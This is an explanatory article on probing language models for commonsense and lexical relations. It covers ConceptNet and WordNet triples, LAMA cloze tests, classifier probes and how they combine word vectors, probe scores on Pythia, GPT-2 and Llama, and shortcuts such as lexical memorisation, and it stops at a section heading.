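# Probing language models for commonsense relations: what probe accuracy shows and how input edits test reliance

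## What is a commonsense relation, and what would it mean for a language model to know one?

Commonsense relations are links between everyday concepts. For example, a robin is a kind of bird, a knife is for cutting, and exercise makes people sweat. These relations are part of commonsense knowledge, which *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) defines roughly as the information that people expect one another to have. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text. Researchers ask whether a model has learned the relations themselves or only which words tend to appear together.

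One way to test whether a language model knows a commonsense relation is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the relation from the model's internal activity. Another is to edit the input text and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model, partly because "the model knows that a robin is a bird" can mean at least three things. Distinguishing those meanings requires some background on where researchers get their relations and what a model computes.

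### Relation triples, ConceptNet and WordNet

Researchers write a relation as a triple, such as (robin, IsA, bird), made up of two concepts and the name of the relation between them. The order matters because every robin is a bird but few birds are robins. Many of the triples in this field come from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts, and WordNet, which is closer to a dictionary.

| Relation | Resource | What the triple (A, relation, B) claims | Example |
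|---|---|---|---|
| IsA | ConceptNet | every A is a B | car → vehicle |
| UsedFor | ConceptNet | the purpose of A is B | bridge → cross water |
| AtLocation | ConceptNet | B is a typical or inherent place for A | butter → refrigerator |
| Causes | ConceptNet | A typically brings about B | exercise → sweat |
| HasProperty | ConceptNet | A has the property B | ice → cold |
| Hypernymy | WordNet | B is a more general term for A | maple → tree |
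| Hyponymy | WordNet | B is a more specific kind of A | tree → maple |
| Meronymy | WordNet | B is a part of A | hat → brim |
| Synonymy | WordNet | A and B mean the same | pipe ↔ tube |
| Antonymy | WordNet | A and B are opposites | wet ↔ dry |

The ConceptNet rows follow the project's documentation page, *Relations*, except that they treat A in AtLocation as the object. The page describes A as the place, but its example puts the object, butter, first. The word pairs in the lower half come from *WordNet* (Miller, 1995).

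ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from members of the public. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a release with over 21 million links. The release also includes facts from WordNet, several other databases, games whose players supply common knowledge, and the online dictionary Wiktionary, which accounts for 18.1 million of the links. But much of the commonsense material, such as the facts that a wheel is part of a car and that a car is for driving, came from the public and the players. The concepts in ConceptNet are plain words and phrases, so a single entry for "lead" covers every meaning of the word.

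In 1985, psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building WordNet, a dictionary based on psychological principles. Its lexicographers grouped words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and coded the links between the sets. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) describe the tests for these links in *Introduction to WordNet*. "Maple" is a hyponym of "tree" if native speakers accept "A maple is a kind of tree", and "brim" is a meronym of "hat" if they accept "A hat has a brim". The meronym test is less reliable for parts of parts: a house has a door and a door has a handle, but "The house has a handle" sounds odd.

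WordNet's developers also recorded only the meanings of words and left general knowledge, such as the fact that trees give shade, to encyclopedias. In 1993 they had not yet recorded what things are for, so the database had no link from "knife" to "cut", a pair that ConceptNet's documentation uses as its example of CapableOf. An open-source project now continues the work as Open English Wordnet (2025) and released its 2025 edition on 31 December 2025.

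### Missing triples

The *robin* entry in ConceptNet 5.8 classes robins as birds, thrushes and vertebrates, and also as musical artists, apparently because of a singer named Robin. It lists mothering her chicks and wintering down south among the things a robin can do, but it does not list flying.

Whether that gap means anything depends on how one interprets a database. The closed-world assumption treats any statement missing from the database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) finds the closed-world assumption reasonable for something like a company's staff records. Most web-scale knowledge bases need the open-world assumption, because their sources are incomplete, extraction software misses some facts in the text, and human editors have limited time.

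A deeper problem with loose relations is that nobody can say what a full list of answers would contain. Razniewski and colleagues use the example of Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count as well. The uses of a knife are similarly hard to list in full. Sometimes, though, a fact that clearly belongs is simply missing. *UnCommonSense* (2022) mentions a commonsense database that lacks the fact that elephants have eyes.

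*Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* (2019) describes such resources as high in quality but low in coverage, and *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) measures both for ConceptNet. Crowd workers judged 96% of a sample of its triples to be true at least sometimes. But ConceptNet contained only 5.47% of the statements in a human-written reference set when near matches counted, and 1.13% when only exact matches did. These percentages measure ConceptNet's overlap with one list, not the share of all everyday truths it has captured. Even so, a triple's absence from ConceptNet is hardly evidence against it, although its presence is good evidence that it holds.

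Experiments need unrelated pairs for contrast. A researcher who draws two concepts at random and labels them "unrelated" because ConceptNet has no link between them will sometimes be wrong. The risk is probably small for IsA and larger for AtLocation, since most household objects can turn up in most rooms. ConceptNet does contain a limited number of explicit negative statements, under relations such as NotCapableOf and NotUsedFor.

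### From text to hidden states to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a 2018 model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A language model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using other tokens in the text. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so the Llama model computes 32 successive hidden states for each token.

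At the end the model turns a hidden state *h* into probabilities with a short formula:

p = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so *Wh* + *b* gives each token a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the final values are positive and add up to one. GPT models predict the next token from the text before it. BERT and its relatives predict a masked (hidden) token from the text on both sides.

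The formula uses only the last layer's hidden state, so whatever a middle layer computes about robins and birds can affect the answer only if the later layers carry it forward.

### The cloze test and LAMA

The most direct way to test such a model is the cloze test, a sentence with a blank to fill in. Kwon and colleagues give the example "children and ___ are opposite", where the right word is "adults", not "kids". Both words are closely related to "children", so the right choice depends on the relation stated in the sentence.

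In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built a large set of such tests, called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). For the commonsense part, they took 11,458 ConceptNet triples, covering 16 relations, in which the second concept is a single token. For each triple, they found a sentence from Open Mind Common Sense that contains both concepts, blanked out the second one, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The larger version of BERT ranked the expected word first 19.2% of the time. A baseline that ranks words by how often they are the answer for that relation scored 4.8%. These scores, from 2019 models with at most 340 million parameters, are now of historical interest only. A few years later, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-3 did much better than GPT-1 and GPT-2 on a similar test.

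Petroni and colleagues defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence stating that fact. This is clear and easy to measure, but it can underestimate or overestimate what a model knows. For "A pond is for ___", the expected word was "fish", but BERT ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" higher, all sensible answers. LAMA, their benchmark, removes other answers from the ranking if its data list them as valid, but a true answer that nobody listed still counts against the model. Petroni and colleagues also warn that a model may answer correctly because certain words often occur together, without any grasp of the sentence. They found that, for some relations, a given model does better with some phrasings than others, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on what it knows.

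### Decodable, expressed, relied on

A relation is *decodable* if a probe predicts it from the model's hidden states better than suitable controls do. Researchers train the probe while keeping the model fixed. For (robin, IsA, bird), the probe might receive the hidden states for a text that mentions robins and birds and choose between IsA, UsedFor and no relation. One correct choice is weak evidence, so in practice decodability is a claim about many pairs.

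The relation is *expressed* if it shows in the model's own answers. For example, the model might complete "A robin is a kind of ___" with "bird", or answer yes when asked whether robins are birds.

A model *relies* on a relation if its answer causally depends on that relation, so that changing the relation changes the answer. Suppose the question is whether Robin has feathers. A model that relies on the relation uses the fact that robins are birds to answer "yes," so its answer should change to "no" if the text makes clear that this Robin is a fishing boat. A model that has only seen "robin" and "feathers" together many times may still answer "yes." Researchers test for reliance with matched inputs such as minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that decide the answer. Reliance can also vary by question, since the same model could use the fact that robins are birds to answer a question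 about feathers but use a direct association between "robin" and "eggs" to answer one about eggs.

Psychologists argued over a similar question about people, which was whether they store facts such as "has skin" with each animal or derive them from the animal's category. Miller and colleagues recount experiments from 1969 in which subjects took longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it can sing. The experimenters concluded that people store "can sing" with the canary and fetch "has skin" from the general concept of an animal. Others objected that people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", although both birds should be linked to the category in the same way. The question was still unsettled when Miller and colleagues wrote.

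None of the three claims entails either of the others. A model may not use a relation that a probe can decode from it. Researchers train the probe separately, on hidden states that the model has already computed. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's success shows a correlation between those states and the property, but not whether the model uses the property in its predictions. A middle layer could contain the information the probe needs while later layers discard it, in which case the model would neither express the relation nor rely on it.

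Correct answers do not show that a model knows a relation either. "Bird" is a likely answer for the blank in almost any sentence about robins, and a model could produce it from the word "robin" alone. The model would then express the relation without relying on it. The relation might also not be decodable, because a probe has to find a pattern that holds across many pairs. A model that stored robin with bird, oak with tree and trout with fish as separate associations could fill in all of those blanks correctly without having a common pattern for the probe to find.

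A model could also rely on a relation that it doesn't state when prompted and that a probe can't detect, though this would be a stranger case. For example, a model might use the fact that robins are birds to answer a question about feathers, yet complete "A robin is a ___" with "symbol", as in a symbol of spring. A probe may miss the relation the model is using because the information is spread over several tokens or takes a form too complex for a small classifier to read.

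### Dictionary relations and looser ones

Much of the probing work concerns the dictionary relations. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) takes all its pairs from WordNet, with 1,000 each for synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy, plus 1,000 random pairs with no relation. These relations are attractive to study because lexicographers have already coded them, and questions such as whether a maple is a tree have definite answers.

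AtLocation and Causes are less clear-cut. Butter is typically in the refrigerator, but it can also be on the table or in a shop, and exercise often doesn't cause sweat. The right label becomes a matter of degree, one concept has many correct partners, and the missing triples are a bigger problem. Models also do much better on some relations than on others. Kwon and colleagues found that a model's top 100 words included less than 20% of ConceptNet's listed answers for AtLocation, but more than 60% for MadeOf.

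Even WordNet's relations differ in kind. Hypernymy holds between meanings, whereas antonymy holds between particular words. Miller and colleagues note that "rise" and "fall" are antonyms, but that most people hesitate to call "rise" and "descend" antonyms. A finding about hypernymy and hyponymy therefore bears fairly directly on IsA, which ConceptNet's documentation equates with WordNet's hyponym relation. For AtLocation or Causes, it is only a reason to repeat the experiment with those relations.

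## How is a relation probe built, and what scores does it reach?

To build a relation probe, a researcher collects word pairs with known relations, puts them into sentences, runs the model on the sentences and trains a classifier on the hidden states. The score depends on the word pairs as well as the model, so two probes of the same model can score very differently.

Diera and Scherp applied the method to Pythia-70M (6 layers, 70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). All three models predict the next token, and none has had further training to follow instructions.

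### Choosing pairs and putting them in sentences

Diera and Scherp used 1,000 word pairs for each of five classes, four of which are WordNet relations and one of which is random pairs. They included only lowercase words of at least three letters and checked that the random pairs, such as "dog" and "table", were unrelated.

The choice of unrelated pairs affects how hard the task is. "Dog" and "table" belong to different subjects, so a probe can reject the pair without detecting much about relations. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) uses two test sets with harder false pairs. LEDS has 1,385 true pairs of a word and its hypernym, which are shuffled to make the false pairs, so the same words occur in both. BLESS pairs each of 200 nouns with random words, with its parts, and with other members of its category. Diera and Scherp have no class for members of the same category,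 so their probe never has to distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "a dog and a cat are both animals".

They then set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing, with no word appearing in any inflected form in both the training and test pairs (a lemma-disjoint split). Otherwise the probe could score well just by learning that "animal" usually goes with one label, an example of lexical memorisation.

Finally, they put each pair into three neutral sentences: "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together". This gives 15,000 sentences, about 3,000 of them for testing. Each class has about 600 test sentences but only about 200 test pairs, which affects the scores' precision.

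### Turning a sentence into one vector

In each layer, the attention component moves information between tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to a running total, the residual stream, and passes it to the next layer. Diera and Scherp trained separate probes on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream scored best overall, and using only the attention or MLP output lowered scores most for synonymy.

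A ten-token sentence has ten hidden states at each layer, but the classifier needs a single vector of fixed length. Diera and Scherp averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, including those for filler such as "The word" and "relates to":

x = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

For Llama 3.1 8B, *x* is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Other researchers keep a separate vector for each word. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, average only over the pieces of a single word. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, use the hidden state of the last token in each person's name.

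Diera and Scherp's probe applies a linear classifier to an average of token hidden states, so its score equals the average of the scores it would give each token alone. The probe therefore cannot itself compare A with B. It can add up clues from the individual words, and it can detect a comparison the model has already computed. In these models, any such comparison must be in the hidden state of B or a later token, because the hidden state of A depends only on A and the text before it.

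### Combining two word vectors

A researcher who keeps two vectors has to combine them. Let e_w be the first word's vector, e_v the second word's vector, and z_r the probe's score for relation *r*. Three common methods are based on different assumptions about how the model arranges words in space.

| Method | Score z_r | Geometric claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | a_r·e_w + c_r·e_v | First words of the relation lie in one region and second words in another |
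| Difference | d_r·(e_v − e_w) | The step from the first word to the second points in a similar direction for every pair |
| Bilinear | e_wᵀ W_r e_v | Each first word has its own direction, and its partners lie that way |

a_r, c_r and d_r are lists of learned weights, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The table leaves out the constant that a linear classifier usually adds.

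**Concatenation** puts the two vectors end to end. Roller and Erk show that a linear classifier then adds a separate score for each word, with no interaction between them. Suppose that (cat, animal) and (sofa, furniture) are correct, while (cat, furniture) and (sofa, animal) are wrong. The correct pairs contain the same words in the same positions as the wrong pairs, so both sets have the same total score, and no threshold can separate them. The classifier can learn that "animal" looks like a hypernym, but not which words it is a hypernym of. A probe with an additional, nonlinear layer does not have this limit.

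**Vector difference** has the same weakness, as Roller and Erk point out, because d_r·(e_v − e_w) also splits into one score for each word. Its appeal comes from word analogies. In older systems that give each word one fixed vector, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Poland" lands close to "Warsaw", as if adding the same vector to any country gave its capital.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested this idea on 12,458 pairs from 15 relations. Some of the relations were close to ConceptNet's looser ones, such as cause or purpose (cook, eat) and location (aquarium, fish). The researchers grouped the difference vectors automatically and compared the groups with the true relations. The best vectors scored about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Grammatical relations such as "know" and "knew" formed tight groups, while meaning relations grouped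 less well. A classifier trained on the differences was very accurate when every pair had one of the 15 relations, but did poorly when the test included random pairs. Adding artificial negative examples to the training data helped substantially.

A strict version of the idea requires the same offset for every pair. *Why PairDiff works?* (2017) describes one such model, TransE, which adds the relation's vector to the first word's vector and measures the distance to the second word's vector. This cannot work for symmetric relations. If the offset from "wet" to "dry" equals the offset from "dry" to "wet", it must be zero, so opposites would have the same vector. Vylomova and colleagues left symmetric relations out of their data. Hypernymy has a different problem. If the same offset leads from both "robin" and "ostrich" to "bird", then "robin" and "ostrich" must have the same vector.

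**The bilinear score** multiplies every number in e_w by every number in e_v and gives each product its own weight, so the effect of one word depends on the other. Cao and colleagues explain the geometry by holding the first word fixed. W_rᵀe_w is then a direction in space, and the probe tests whether the word's partners lie further along it than other words do. The direction for "cat" can point towards "animal" while the direction for "sofa" points towards "furniture". A linear classifier on concatenated vectors cannot change the direction with the first word.

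The bilinear score also handles word order. Swapping the two words has the same effect as transposing the matrix (exchanging its rows and columns). Hyponymy should therefore have the transpose of hypernymy's matrix, and a symmetric relation should have a matrix equal to its own transpose. But the matrix is large, with about 16.8 million weights per relation on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8,192 for concatenation.

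Kim and colleagues compared a bilinear probe against two alternatives, a constant offset and a linear map, which multiplies the first word's vector by a matrix to predict the second's. They trained small 12-layer models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families, but withheld all the "father" and "mother" facts for half of the families. Some of the models learned to infer the missing facts. In one of these, the bilinear probe scored above 95% in the middle layers, while the other two stayed near or below the one-third expected from guessing. In a model that had not learned to infer the missing facts, all three probes did badly. These models were trained only on family facts, so models trained on ordinary text may arrange their knowledge differently. Cao and colleagues tested bilinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B under stricter controls, and the scores were far lower.

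Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a geometry specific to IsA. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. The region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird" because eagles have all the attributes of birds, plus others. This also explains why IsA holds in only one direction, since the "bird" region does not lie inside the "eagle" region.

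### Fitting and testing the classifier

Diera and Scherp used multinomial logistic regression, a standard method that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce in their chapter on text classification. The probe gives each relation *r* a list of weights w_r and a constant b_r, and computes:

P(r | x) = exp(w_r·x + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·x + b_s)

The sum runs over all five classes. The formula is the softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into word probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the probe predicts the class with the highest probability. The boundary between any two classes r and s is flat, because the probe chooses between them by the sign of (w_r − w_s)·x + (b_r − b_s).

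Before fitting the probe, Diera and Scherp rescaled each number in *x* to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the training sentences. They trained a separate probe for every layer.

On Llama 3.1 8B, each probe has 20,485 parameters and is trained on about 4,000 pairs. It could probably fit almost any labels for those pairs, even meaningless ones, so only its score on held-out pairs is informative. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, as Belinkov recounts. Some prefer linear probes because a more complex probe may compute features that the model itself does not use. Others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain.

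### Scores on four relations

The table gives the accuracy for each class at its best layer, along with the average over all layers for Llama.

| Class | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
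| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

With five classes of equal size, guessing would give 0.20, so even the weakest of these scores is more than twice chance. But each score is the share of one class's test sentences that the probe labels correctly, so a probe that assigns one label too often will score higher on that class and lower on the others. The Llama scores are high for all five classes, which rules out an extreme bias of this kind, but a smaller bias could still explain a difference of a few points between two relations.

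Diera and Scherp conclude that antonymy is the easiest relation and synonymy the hardest. The evidence for antonymy is strong, since it ranks easiest of the four relations in every model. The evidence for synonymy is weaker, since it is practically tied with hypernymy at Llama's best layer, and hypernymy is harder on the average over layers.

Diera and Scherp report a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 for most of the best-layer scores, which is roughly what 600 independent test sentences would give. But the test set has three sentences for each of about 200 pairs, and if the probe tends to get all three right or all three wrong, the true margin is closer to ±0.06. The best-layer scores are also slightly too high, because they picked the best layer using the same test sentences they used to score it.

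One likely reason antonymy scores highest is that opposites often occur together. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that antonyms share a sentence more often than chance would predict, often in a fixed order with the more common word first. A model trained on such text may respond distinctively when "cold" follows "hot", and a probe could learn to recognise that response. The probe would then be detecting how often the two words occur together, which is only indirect evidence that they are opposites.

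Scores rise with model size for every class. But Llama was also trained on far more text than the other two models, and its longer vectors give the probe more features to use, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Probe accuracy also depends on the wording of the sentence. Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the two words alone. Accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with the new sentence and to 0.55 with the bare words. The best layer's accuracy, originally 0.84, rose to 0.92 with the new sentence and fell to 0.74 with the bare words. They infer that the information is still there and that the probes are just badly calibrated for the new wording. That may be right, but a researcher would have to know in advance which layer to trust.

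### Where in the model the relation is readable

Diera and Scherp described how accuracy varies with depth using a "centre of mass", the average layer number weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer. On a scale from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer), it was near 0.5 for every relation and model. They take this as a sign that most of the information is in the middle layers.

The centre of mass cannot support that reading by itself, because a probe that did equally well at every layer would also have a value of exactly 0.5. The best layer is more informative, but it varied across relations and models in no consistent order, with wide confidence intervals. On Llama, the best layer scores only 0.02 above the average for synonymy and 0.09 above it for hypernymy. The relations seem to be readable through much of the model, with no particular layer devoted to them. In Kim and colleagues' family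 model, by contrast, the bilinear probe improved sharply at around the sixth of 12 layers.

### Cosine similarity

A simpler idea is to skip the classifier and measure how close the words are. Cosine similarity is the usual measure:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the model placed synonyms close together and antonyms further apart, this measure would separate them.

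Diera and Scherp compared synonyms, antonyms and random words at the first, middle and last stages of each model, this time without the surrounding sentences. Pythia's initial word vectors showed modest differences between synonyms and antonyms, but these differences vanished in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities for all groups became nearly identical, though the groups separated slightly again at Llama's last layer. Yet a probe can identify antonyms on Llama with 98% accuracy.

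Part of the explanation is that opposites occur in similar contexts. "Happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day", so a system that learns from context will give them similar vectors. Hidden states may also share a large common component. If every vector in a layer points mostly in the same direction, every cosine will be close to 1, even if the vectors differ in smaller ways. Diera and Scherp's probe is less affected by this because rescaling subtracts the average of each number, and the probe can then give large weights to the few numbers that matter. The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the cosine measure used none.

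Cosine similarity cannot distinguish hypernymy from hyponymy. The two relations differ only in the order of the words, and cosine similarity is the same for (dog, animal) and (animal, dog).

### Reversing the word order

A probe that detects direction should switch its prediction between hypernymy and hyponymy when the two words swap places. Diera and Scherp tested this on their hypernymy, hyponymy and unrelated pairs by scoring each set in its original order, then again with the words reversed and the labels swapped.

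| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

The original-order scores for hypernymy and hyponymy are higher than in the main experiment, probably because the probe had three possible labels instead of five, which puts chance at about 0.33.

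The Llama probe uses word order. A probe that ignored order would give the same answer to a pair and its reversal, and at most one of those answers could be right, so its accuracies on the original and reversed pairs could not add up to more than 1. For Llama they add up to 1.69 for hypernymy and 1.54 for hyponymy. If both scores come from the same layer, the probe must have labelled at least 69% of the hypernymy pairs and 54% of the hyponymy pairs correctly in both orders. For hyponymy in Pythia, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10%.

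Diera and Scherp also conclude from the larger drop for hyponymy that models represent hierarchies in a biased way that favours hypernymy. This is harder to accept. A hyponymy pair in reverse order is a hypernymy pair. If both sets were random samples of the same WordNet links, the probe should do about as well on reversed hyponymy pairs as on the original hypernymy pairs, but on Llama it scored 0.65 on the reversed hyponymy pairs and 0.88 on the original hypernymy pairs. So the two sets probably differ in something besides word order, and the probe has learned to use that difference. The sampling method could be responsible, because many WordNet entries have no hyponyms, so picking an entry and looking up a hyponym selects different links from picking an entry and looking up its hypernym.

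Diera and Scherp also don't make clear which order they call hypernymy. They give "dog → animal" as the example in their overview of the data, but apply the label to "The word animal relates to dog" when they describe the reversal test. The calculations above hold under either convention, but any claim that going from the specific to the general is easier for models, or harder, depends on which convention the paper used.

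### Part of speech as a possible cue

The five classes may also differ in their mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Diera and Scherp matched the overall mix in their dataset to WordNet's (66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives), but they do not report the mix within each relation.

The mix of relations cannot be the same for every part of speech. WordNet TreeWalk's *links/parts of speech*, a chart of WordNet's links, lists hypernyms for nouns and verbs but not for adjectives, while all three have antonyms. Schulte im Walde (2020) gives the linguistic background: hypernymy is a natural way to organise nouns but an unnatural one for adjectives, whose core relation is antonymy. The adjective pairs in Diera and Scherp's data, about 550 out of 5,000, must therefore all be synonyms, antonyms or unrelated words. A probe that detects adjectives can rule out hypernymy and hyponymy without comparing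 the two words, and the lemma-disjoint split does not prevent this.

This cue could account for only part of the results. Even if all 550 adjective pairs were antonyms, a rule that labels every adjective pair an antonym would find only 55% of the antonyms, well short of 98%. Adjectives also can't help separate hypernymy from hyponymy, although a different balance of nouns and verbs in the two sets could. Training a second probe only on the words' parts of speech would show how well the cue alone predicts the relations. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by using only nouns, the one part of speech that has all six of the relations they study.

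## How can a probe score well without detecting the relation?

A probe is trained to predict labels, and it can do this without detecting the relation if something else predicts them, such as a single word or a shared sentence. It can also score well on held-out pairs if the same shortcut works there.

### Lexical memorisation

The best-known shortcut is to use only one of the two words. Levy and colleagues (2015) named it lexical memorisation in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, a study of classifiers that predict relations from word vectors. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives an example. If the training data label (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) as hypernym pairs, a classifier may learn that "animal" is a typical hypernym. It will then accept any new pair that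 ends in "animal".

Suppose a dataset has 100 related pairs and 100 unrelated pairs. The second word is a general one, such as "animal" or "tool", in 90 of the related pairs but only 10 of the unrelated ones. A rule that ignores the first word and answers "related" only when the second word is general would be 90% accurate.

| Invented data | General second word | Specific second word | Rule is right on |
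|---|---|---|---|
| 100 related pairs | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 unrelated pairs, original | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 unrelated pairs, rebuilt | 90 | 10 | 10 |

On the original data the rule gets 180 of 200 pairs right, or 90%. Now suppose a researcher rebuilds the unrelated pairs from the same general words, for example (hammer, animal) and (cow, tool). The rule gets 100 of 200 right, or 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If *p* is the share of related pairs with a general second word and *q* is the share of unrelated pairs with one, then on balanced data:

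accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

The rule therefore gains only from the difference between *p* and *q*. A probe that scored 93% on the original data would be three points ahead of a rule that doesn't use the first word.

Such an imbalance can arise unintentionally because many specific words share the same few hypernyms. A list of true hypernym pairs therefore often repeats words like "animal", while a second word chosen at random is seldom so general.

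*HyperLex* (2016) found this behaviour in models trained to predict ratings of how far one thing is a type of another. The models gave high scores even to clear negatives such as (plant, animal). The same behaviour helped them on a random test set, where many pairs ending in "animal" did deserve high ratings. When the training and test pairs shared no words, almost all the ordinary regression models failed to beat methods that involve no training.

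### General words and word classes

Separating the training and test vocabularies prevents a probe from relying on having seen "animal" in training, but it can still detect that "animal" is the kind of word that is often a hypernym. Roller and Erk listed the words whose vectors best matched the features their classifier had learned. Words from the training data should have dominated the list if the classifier had only memorised them, but the list included hypernyms that were not in the data and words unrelated to its subject matter. They concluded that the classifier detects features typical of hypernyms. Such a classifier would still wrongly accept (animal, sofa), because the general word comes first.

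A probe can score well by detecting which word in a pair is general, because the vectors do distinguish general words from specific ones. But hypernymy is a relation between two words, and the probe can judge each word's generality separately. Such a probe would even pass the reversal test, because swapping the words moves the general word to the other position and flips the probe's answer. The lemma-disjoint split that Diera and Scherp used does not prevent this. Their unrelated pairs are random words, so their probe seldom has to reject a pair like (sofa, animal), in which the second word is general but is not a hypernym of the first.

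Other relations have their own typical words. Vylomova and colleagues trained a classifier on collective nouns such as (army, ants), and it learned to detect animal names. Another classifier accepted (turn, took) as the present and past of one verb because it detected the two tenses but not that the verbs were different.

The effect was largest for the whole-part relation, as in (airplane, cockpit). When Vylomova and colleagues added random pairs to the test, the classifier for this relation still found 96% of the true pairs (recall), but only 13% of the pairs it accepted were correct (precision).

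They then retrained it with false pairs made by reversing true pairs or by combining the first word of one true pair with the second word of another. Precision rose to 95%, while recall fell to 84%. The recombined pairs contain the same kinds of words as the true ones, so the kind of word no longer predicts the label. For collective nouns, the same retraining cut recall from 74% to 41%, which suggests that the original classifier had identified many of the true pairs just because they contained an animal word.

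Hypernymy could have the same problem, even though its precision was 95% before the retraining. Random pairs are a weak test of hypernymy because few of them have a word like "animal" in the right position. A classifier that only checked for such a word would reject nearly all of them but still accept (animal, sofa).

### Hypernymy in BERT

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, built a dataset in which the one-word rule should fail. Half the pairs were true, such as (skyscraper, building). The rest used a wrong hypernym from the same broad group as the right one, such as (skyscraper, vehicle), since buildings and vehicles are both objects. Each word appeared in its own sentence from Wikipedia. The probe had one hidden layer, and its input included the two word vectors, their difference and their element-by-element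 product, so it could compare the words.

| Input to the probe | Hypernym seen in training, hyponym new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT vector for the hypernym only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Best older word vectors, both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Always giving the same answer | 50% | 50% |

The probe was very accurate when its training data had paired "building" with other examples of buildings. When neither word had appeared in training, it did little better than chance and no better than a probe trained on older word vectors that ignore context. Most of the errors (79.4%) were false pairs that the probe classified as true.

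Simple lexical memorisation cannot explain the 92.8% score, because a probe that saw only the hypernym scored about 50%. Ravichander and colleagues did not report the same check for the hyponym. The probe more likely learned a separate test for each hypernym. It could learn what the vectors of buildings have in common from examples of buildings and non-buildings. It could then recognise "cottage" as a building without learning anything that applies to birds or trees. The pairs come from a set with only nine hypernyms, so nine such tests would be enough.

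That explanation also has a weakness, because older word vectors place similar things close together too but reached only 62.5%. Either BERT's vectors separate the categories much more clearly, or the probe found some other cue in the sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues take the low score on new words as a sign that BERT has no systematic representation of hypernymy that such a probe can find. But there were only nine hypernyms, and some were held back for testing, so the probe had very few categories from which to learn what "is a kind of" means in general. Diera and Scherp used far more varied pairs and got a hypernymy score of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for guessing, on GPT-2, a model of about the same age and size as BERT. Some of the 0.56 may come from the general-word shortcut. Still, the BERT result is better evidence that the 92.8% was inflated than that BERT lacks the relation.

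### Words that share a sentence

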